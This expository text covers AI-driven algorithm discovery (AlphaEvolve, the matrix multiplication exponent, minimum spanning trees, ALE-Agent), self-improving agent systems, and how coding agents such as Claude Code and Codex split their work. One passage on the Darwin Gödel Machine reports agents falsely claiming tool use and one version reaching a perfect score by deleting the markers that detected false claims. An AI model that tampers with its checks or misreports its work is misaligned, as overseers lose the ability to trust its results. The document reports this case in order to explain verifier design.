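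The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so everything the system learns about the problem is in the collection of programs and is lost if nobody saves them.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, the best-known early system of this kind, in December 2023. It could change only one short function inside a program that people had written. Its most famous result was a large cap set, which is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. The function decided the order in which the program tried adding points to the set. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had been 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check the result by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third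 point is never in the set.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more flexible successor, which can rewrite whole files of code in any programming language. Its users still have to do a lot of the thinking. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who work with AlphaEvolve, the problem as a user first states it is often unsuitable for the search. For example, a user might ask for a better lower bound on a kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. If the verifier only checked whether an arrangement breaks the record, almost every attempt would score zero and the scores would not guide the search. The user needs a measure of partial success, such as how much the spheres overlap.

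A verifier can also accept a faulty program. If it tests each program on only a few hundred inputs, it may miss errors on the others, and a search that tries thousands of programs is quite likely to find one that passes despite such errors. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes a stricter method. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 looked for versions of well-known quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources, with formal verification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For a simulation of nuclear fusion, they reduced the amount of computation by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338. They also made a common routine for computing the arcsine 290 times faster. These are large improvements to existing solvers rather than the first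 solvers for their problems.

### Faster matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, or eight for 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a formula that needs only seven. It still works if the four entries are themselves matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into quarters, cut those into quarters, and so on. If $n = 2^k$, this takes

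$$7^k = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, that means 49 instead of 64.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a formula for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that needs only 48 multiplications. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. The researchers supplied the scoring program and a standard program that searches for such formulas. AlphaEvolve rewrote the search program, and the new version found the formula.

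Whether AlphaEvolve's formula is new depends on which earlier formulas count. Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Waksman's formula therefore doesn't work on a matrix cut into blocks, while AlphaEvolve's does.

Repeated use of the 48-product formula gives an exponent of $\log_4 48 \approx 2.79$, which is far from the theoretical record. Theorists want to know $\omega$, the lowest exponent that any algorithm can approach, and they have other ways of bounding it:

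| Date | Upper bound on $\omega$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and others |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Researchers with AlphaEvolve |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | An OpenAI model |

The bounds from 1990 to August 2026 all come from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. Its best versions lead to a large optimisation problem, and a better solution gives a lower exponent. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) first restated the problem to solve it in a larger setting. They then designed a new optimisation algorithm and had AlphaEvolve refine it. The team included people who had set earlier records. Most of the ideas seem to have come from the researchers, and AlphaEvolve improved a tool they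 were already using.

The gain was also tiny. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 saves about 0.2% of the operations, if we ignore constant factors:

$$\left(10^6\right)^{0.000162} \approx 1.002$$

Going from there to 2.25 saves a factor of about five. (For actual matrices neither matters, because the constant factors in these methods are enormous.)

The result in the last row of the table meets the test for a new framework. In 2015, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to the construction behind all the recent records, can't give a bound below 2.3078. AlphaEvolve could not have reached 2.25, however well it had solved the optimisation problem. OpenAI's model started instead from identities for multiplying polynomials. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), a paper that explains and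 extends the proof, describes it as "using new ideas". Polynomial identities are old, but nobody had used them to get such a bound.

The model proved that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later supplied an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better. According to an old conjecture, multiplying two large matrices should take hardly any longer than writing out their entries. This second proof contradicts it, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

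These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 research questions. The published results now cover 375 lines of research. If each of these came from one question, the model produced something worth publishing for about one question in eleven. That would be a very high rate for open problems, but the model would still be unlikely to solve any particular one. The published results took about three hours of computing on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

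### ALE-Agent's win in a programming contest

In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the company Sakana AI, finished ahead of 804 human participants to win a four-hour contest in devising an algorithm for an unfamiliar problem. The contest, AHC058, was run by the Japanese company AtCoder, which sets optimisation problems for which nobody expects a perfect solution and uses a program to rank the entries by score. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300.

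The contestants had to write a program that plans 500 steps of investment in a factory. Some machines produce apples, and the machines at each higher level build those one level below. Investing early in the higher levels yields more apples later, much like compound interest.

ALE-Agent's program first builds a plan greedily, choosing whatever looks best at each step. A simple greedy method treats a machine that isn't running yet as worthless, because it produces nothing. ALE-Agent gave such machines a "virtual power", which values them as if they were already working.

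The program then improves the plan by simulated annealing. It makes a random change and keeps it if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the "temperature" $T$ gradually decreases. At a temperature of 10, the program accepts a loss of 10 points 37% of the time, but at a temperature of 2 it does so less than 1% of the time. Accepting some losses early on lets it escape from plans that no small change can improve.

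Small changes were not enough in this contest, because moving from one overall investment strategy to another takes many of them and most of the plans in between are bad. ALE-Agent therefore added three kinds of change that rebuild a large part of the plan at once with the greedy method. Sakana AI found that these contributed significantly to the final score.

Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models and did not anticipate the agent's annealing method. But Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, pointed out that the human runner-up also used large changes to escape bad plans. Greedy construction, annealing and large changes are all old techniques. The agent combined them unusually well, though the runner-up arrived at a similar combination in the same four hours.

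Nochide thought that people had still done better at the greedy part, which requires insight from experiments, and that the agent made up for this by running an overwhelming number of trials. The win was also atypical. It was ALE-Agent's first, and its overall rating put it 66th among active contestants.

### Searching for better agents

A harness is a program too, so the same loop can improve the agent itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to systems such as the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody knows how to prove this about an agent that runs on a language model, so current systems test each change on a set of tasks.

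Automated Design of Agentic Systems, which Hu, Lu and Clune published in 2024, has a model write new agents as Python programs. After testing each agent, the system adds it to an archive, which the model draws on to write the next one. The best agents outscored human-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and by 14.4 points on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. The agents found with MGSM also outscored human designs by 25.9 points on GSM8K, a set of English word problems, and by 13.2 points on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. But MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, so these results show transfer only to closely related problems.

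In that system the model that writes the agents never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, removes this restriction by starting with a simple coding agent that modifies its own code. Each modified agent takes a programming test, and those that still work join an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% at fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on programming exercises in several languages. The improvements also helped when the researchers replaced the underlying model, so they were not specific to one model.

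The changes were fairly ordinary, such as better tools for editing files and having the agent review several candidate solutions. Many human developers had added similar features to their own harnesses, so the system was building from known methods. Newer models have also passed these scores with simple harnesses, which suggests that the search was partly making up for the weaknesses of older models.

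One run shows why the agent must not be able to tamper with the verifier. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

A successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025), changes how the system picks the next agent to modify. An agent that scores well doesn't necessarily produce good descendants, so this version judges each agent by how well its descendants have done. Its developers ran the search with a small model, GPT-5 mini, and then tested the best agent with GPT-5 on a related collection of software bugs. The agent matched the best human-designed agents. This usefully tests whether the agent's design transfers to a different model, although the task was still fixing bugs.

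### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose four villages, A, B, C and D, need a shared cable network. Connecting A and B costs 1, B and C costs 2, A and C costs 3, C and D costs 4, and B and D costs 5. The cheapest network, called a minimum spanning tree, uses the cables AB, BC and CD, for a total of 7. The usual way to find one is to sort the possible connections by cost and add each in turn, starting with the cheapest, unless it would close a loop.

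With $m$ connections, sorting takes time proportional to $m \log m$. Computer scientists have known since 1995 of a method that takes time proportional to $m$ on average, but it relies on random choices. The best method without random choices was slower by a factor $\alpha$, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any input that could physically exist. Whether this factor could be removed was a famous open question. Course notes from the University of Alberta list it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

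On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) answered this question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

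A search loop like AlphaEvolve's could hardly have found this result. Running the program on examples can't reveal a factor that never exceeds 4, because a faster computer or tidier code would make a bigger difference. The claim also covers every possible graph, so only a proof can establish it, and there is no obvious way to score an unfinished proof by how close it is to completion.

*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) outlines the proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song showed that the number of comparisons between costs need only be proportional to $m$. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the smallest number of comparisons that any method needs, though that number was unknown. So a linear-time algorithm had existed for 24 years, but nobody had found a strategy with few enough comparisons to prove that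 it was linear. The model contributed new mathematics that completes this older human construction.

It is hard to say whether this piece counts as a new framework. Specialists had failed to answer the question for decades, so the idea was clearly not easy to find. But there is no theorem about the limits of older methods to settle the matter, as there was for matrix multiplication.

The result has no immediate practical use. The first explicit bound was 944 comparisons per connection, while sorting a million connections takes about 19 per connection. By the end of November, Zadeh had reduced the bound to 5.824 and shown that every method needs at least 1.641 in the worst case. These figures count only comparisons.

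In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve many optimisation problems even approximately. A computer had checked the proof, but in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, Moshkovitz describes it as so badly written that one can't read it without AI help. Having people rewrite the argument made a difference. Moshkovitz also found that the proof introduces a "completely new" code, a mathematical construction unlike those specialists had been using. So a proof checker can confirm that an invention works without helping anyone understand it well enough to build on it.

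### Who chooses the problem and who uses the solution

People chose the problem in all of these cases, as they did with the chess engines, and they mostly chose famous ones. Success on a famous problem is easier to recognise because specialists know the previous best result. Earlier researchers had also done part of the work, since over decades they had established that the problems were worth solving and had often produced the tools.

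The way results were judged varied more. For AlphaEvolve and ALE-Agent, people wrote a scoring program in advance, and the system then worked without them. For the spanning tree, the authors checked the results themselves. Human judgment was also the bottleneck in much older systems. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules for solving problems, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Automatic scores and proof checkers have removed much of this dependence in the fields that have them.

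Systems also differ in whether they use what they invent. The Darwin Gödel Machine does so immediately, because its invention is the next version of itself. AlphaEvolve does so indirectly. It sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which shortened training by about 1%, but engineers had to deploy the new code. ALE-Agent summarised what it learned from each round of trials and used the summary in the next, but the program that won the contest solves only that contest's problem.

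GPT-6.2 Astra's weights did not change when it found the argument about spanning trees. In a new conversation, it will know about the result only if it finds the paper or someone supplies it. A later model could learn the result by training on literature that contains it. Meanwhile, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) already lists the new algorithm, alongside the randomised one from 1995, as a component of a method for finding a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network in two.

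## How agents in use divide the work

Most people who use an agent want a bug fixed or a website updated, and they don't care whether the agent calls an existing program, writes a new one or leaves everything to the language model. The choice depends partly on which parts the agent's makers have given it and what it may do without asking permission.

### What the products consist of

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming, though Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says it can help with anything a user can do from a command line. Claude, a general language model, decides on each step, and Claude Code is the harness around it. The harness gives the model tools to read, search and edit files, search the web and use a shell, a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have the same basic design but use their own companies' models.

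The core of such an agent can be very small. An outside analysis by vrungta, in *Claude Code Architecture (Reverse Engineered)*, recommends a loop of about 50 lines, a few simple tools and a shell. Most of what an agent can use comes from elsewhere:

| Component | What it contributes | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Decisions, text and code | The AI company, by training it |
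| Harness | The loop, permissions and management of context | The AI company's developers |
| Installed programs | Compilers, search programs, chess engines | Other programmers, often long ago |
| Connections to outside services | Data and actions beyond the user's computer | The services' owners or other developers |
| Skills | Procedures for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts | Users, companies or agents |
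| Project instructions and memory | Rules and facts about one project | Users and the agent |
| Sub-agents | Separate sessions for parts of a task | The same model, with its own instructions |
| Scripts written during the task | Whatever is missing | The agent |

Users and agents can both contribute to some of these parts. OpenAI's *Customization*, a guide to setting up Codex, advises users to correct the agent's mistaken assumptions and have it add the corrections to AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions. Claude Code also saves notes for itself, such as a user's preferences, and loads up to 200 lines of them when a new session starts.

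Agents mostly connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format that Anthropic published in 2024. Without a common format, connecting 10 harnesses to 100 services could take 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, it takes 110, one for each harness and each service. OpenAI describes Codex as the host, the connection inside it as the client, and the external program as the server. A server can offer tools, data to read and ready-made prompts. The model requests an MCP tool much as it would any other, and the client passes the request to the server.

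According to OpenAI's training slides, *Codex 201 Advanced Setup and Repeatable Workflows*, a tool that uses MCP works in different harnesses, but the developer has less control over how much it adds to the model's context. Descriptions of 500 tools, at 200 tokens each, would take up 100,000 tokens before the agent had done anything. Claude Code therefore loads only the tools' names and some general instructions from each server, and the model searches for a full description when it needs one. At 5 tokens each, the 500 names would take up 2,500 tokens.

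### One repair, step by step

Suppose a programmer is writing a chess engine and its perft test fails. From the starting position there are 4,865,609 legal sequences of five moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, but the engine finds 258 fewer. The programmer asks an agent to fix the failing test. The work might go like this:

1. The agent runs the test. People wrote the program that runs it, and the correct count comes from a published table.
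2. The model reads the result and suspects that the engine is missing a special kind of move. It uses no other solver for this.
3. The agent writes a short script that makes each of White's 20 possible first moves and has both the new engine and Stockfish count the continuations. Where the counts differ, the script does the same for the next move, until it reaches a single position. A white pawn on e5 could capture a black pawn that has just gone from d7 to d5, but the new engine doesn't list this en passant capture. The agent made the script on the spot, while people made Stockfish.
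4. The agent searches the project for the code that generates pawn moves. The search program is an old one, but the model chose the search terms.
5. The model reads that code and writes the missing rule. The editing tool only puts the new text into the file.
6. The agent runs the test again and gets the right count.

Anthropic describes a similar sequence, without the script, for the request "fix the failing tests". None of the existing programs could have repaired the chess engine. Stockfish contains a correct move generator, but someone still had to think of comparing the engine with it. The script is a tiny specialist solver that finds differences between two engines, and the agent may delete it when the job is done.

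Longer tasks also need written plans. *Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, another set of OpenAI slides, describes a run in which GPT-5.2-Codex worked for 25 hours and produced 45,000 lines of code. Separate files held the goals, the milestones with their checks, the design principles and a record of progress. The run used 13 million tokens, or about 290 per line of code. A line is usually about ten tokens long, so nearly all the tokens went into other work, such as reading files, testing and revising earlier attempts.

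### A few general tools or many special ones

Agents built around a shell seem to have few tools partly because the shell counts as one, even though the model can use it to start any program on the computer. If Stockfish is installed, for example, the agent doesn't need a separate chess tool. Codex can also operate desktop applications through their ordinary windows and buttons, which OpenAI calls computer use, so it can work with programs that nobody has adapted for agents.

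General tools also let the model combine programs in ways their developers never planned, as with the two chess engines. If the developer had offered only a tool called `best_move`, the agent could not have used Stockfish for this repair, because it needed Stockfish's move counts.

The move towards general systems goes beyond tools. Ren and colleagues describe a shift from agents with task-specific models or handmade modules to agents that use one large model for many kinds of work, with natural language as the common interface. Google DeepMind is reorganising in a similar way. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reports that the lab is giving up separate teams for single projects, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in favour of a general approach to science and products.

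Specialist solvers still exist, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists "specialized models" for video, music, interactive worlds and robots alongside the general ones. A general agent can write a program that draws a simple animation, but for realistic video it would probably do better to call Veo, the specialised video model.

Ready-made programs are also useful for steps that should come out the same every time. In the Amazon warehouse system, using functions written in advance led to fewer mistakes than writing new database queries for each alarm. OpenAI recommends backing up written rules with linters and type checkers, which detect particular kinds of mistakes in code. A linter applies its rules whenever it runs, even if the model has stopped following an instruction partway through a long session.

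The same guide advises users to install an existing package for a workflow and to write a skill only if there isn't one. An agent set up this way seldom needs to build a solver.

### Sub-agents with the same weights

Many agents can pass part of a task to a sub-agent, which is usually another session of the same model. Ren and colleagues describe any agent as a model with parameters $\theta$ inside a scaffold $\Sigma$, which consists of its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In these terms, a main agent with two sub-agents might be

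$$(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{main}}), \quad (\theta, \Sigma_{\text{tests}}), \quad (\theta, \Sigma_{\text{logs}})$$

All three have the same weights $\theta$. This example follows OpenAI's suggestion that one sub-agent run particular tests while another fetches a live system's logs to look for errors. The sub-agents specialise only through their instructions and tools, whereas the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer specialise through their weights.

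Delegating to a sub-agent saves space in the main agent's context. If a sub-agent reads 50,000 tokens of logs and returns a 500-token summary, the main agent processes only 1% as much text, though the summary may omit an important line.

A sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without the earlier conversation, but it can also start as a fork, with a copy of that conversation. A fresh sub-agent is better for checking the main agent's work because it doesn't start with the same assumptions. A fork is better when the details of the conversation matter. Neither helps much when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. In SkillsBench, agents without a skill rarely used the right statistical method to predict floods, and several of ten more copies of the same model would probably have used the same wrong method.

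Some specialisation is still in the weights of the models these agents use. GPT-5.2-Codex, which did the 25-hour task, is a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI trained further for programming. Claude Code's automatic mode also has a classifier that reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, a much narrower job than the main model's.

Whether an agent divides its work may depend on a product rule. According to *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026), in May 2026 Codex started sub-agents only when a user explicitly asked for them. Claude Code gives the model a tool for starting them. If the two products' logs show Claude delegating more often, the reason may be this rule rather than a better ability to recognise when to delegate.

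Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that general AI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Minsky's society of mind is also made up of many agents, but his are simple parts, whereas a sub-agent that checks logs could also translate a novel or write a chess engine. If all the members are copies of one model, the society also lacks much of the variety that Minsky considered the source of human resourcefulness.

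### Choosing a model for each request

Anthropic recommends its Sonnet model for most programming and the stronger Opus for complex decisions about a program's design. In Claude Code, the user can switch between them with a command. A model router makes this kind of choice automatically. Unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts layer, it sends a whole request to one of several complete models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer.

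A router has to guess how hard a request is before any model has tried it. A short question can be extremely hard, and a long one may need only a summary. If a verifier is available, the system can instead try the cheap model first and call the strong one only when the answer fails the check. Suppose the cheap model costs $c_1$ per request, the strong model costs $c_2$, and a fraction $p$ of the cheap model's answers pass. The average cost is

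$$c_1 + (1-p)\,c_2$$

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per answer, an expensive one costs 10 cents, and 70% of the cheap model's answers pass a check. Trying the cheap model first and sending only the failures to the expensive one costs an average of 4 cents per answer instead of 10. If the check is free, this method saves money as long as more than 10% of the cheap model's answers pass. It works well for a function with good tests. Without a good check, a poor answer from the cheap model may reach the user.

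Routing of this kind mainly saves money and time. Like any selector, a model router can't solve a problem that all its models fail on, so it extends what the system can do only if the models have different strengths.

### What the usage figures show

The largest public count of agents' work comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code. A programmer or an agent proposes a change there by opening a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. According to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%.

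Agents appear to have added to other programming activity more than they have replaced it. In March, agents made about 18 million requests, 17% of the total, leaving roughly 90 million others. In September, they made 110 million, a little over 40%, leaving around 150 million others. People may have used AI for many of the other requests too, since GitHub's count depends on where the first draft came from.

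In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) describes a developer who types a short instruction, walks away and finds a finished change waiting for review a few minutes later. A pull request is only a proposed change, so the count of 110 million doesn't show how many of the agents' changes people accepted. It also doesn't show how long the code stayed in use, or whether the code solved a problem itself or called an existing library.

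A throwaway script, like the one that compared two chess engines, wouldn't appear in GitHub's data, because an agent can write, run and delete it without proposing a change. But Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a file on the user's computer. Researchers with enough of these files could count how often agents call existing programs, write their own and reuse what they wrote.

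It is also hard to tell who writes the skills that people share, because an account name doesn't show whether the account's owner wrote the instructions or asked an agent to write them.

We know more about what happens once agents' code reaches a company's reviewers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at those that had just adopted one with changes at those that had not. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

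Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code written and software released. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows what this implies. Let $A$ be the work AI does and $H$ the work people do, and give the two equal weight, which is my simplification. Output is then

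$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. If $H$ stays the same, doubling $A$ raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The real weights may differ, and better agents could take over some of the human work, which would change the elasticity. For now, people seem to limit how much software gets released. App marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

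In *The New Software Lifecycle*, which introduces a Google white paper, Osmani (2026) describes the programmer's job as moving from writing code to judging it. People therefore still do part of the verification in much of this work, even where agents can run tests themselves.

Usage also depends on cost, permission settings and company policy. In one standard setting, OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder but must ask before running a command that needs the internet. An agent with that setting might write its own solver just to avoid asking the user for permission to download one. Another agent might call an existing solver because writing one would use more tokens. Employers can also influence the usage figures. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups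 by the end of 2025. Programmers with such a target may use an agent for changes they could easily have made themselves.

### How much AI companies delegate their own work

AI companies have good reasons to delegate as much as they can to their own agents, and they have early access to the best models. Across Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% some months later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers reviewed the code. Agents and developers working together also finished one complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

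The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from Google DeepMind's own October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

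These percentages are compatible because most changes involve both. If the 91% and the 88% refer to the same set of changes, at least 79% of all changes had heavy AI involvement and also needed a person:

$$91 + 88 - 100 = 79$$

The 88% doesn't measure how much the person contributed. One developer might have redesigned the whole change, while another reminded the agent twice to add a test.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of this work while people remained involved.

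Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists the tasks involved as designing architectures, adjusting settings, generating training data and debugging. Only a few days earlier, Schock had reported Kavukcuoglu as saying that recursive self-improvement was still some way off.

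The most likely explanation is that the term has two meanings. AI already helps with many parts of building the next model, but it doesn't yet run the whole process. Schock also reports that agents control part of the lab's computing power and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini. The 29 November remark also covers models later than Argon, so some of the difference from the October report may reflect real progress. Still, the remark came without a measurement to set against October's formal assessment.

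Outside observers are similarly divided. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some who see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Google DeepMind's figures fit neither view very well. AI writes three quarters of the lab's production code, far more than ordinary software tools do, but people still help with seven out of eight changes.
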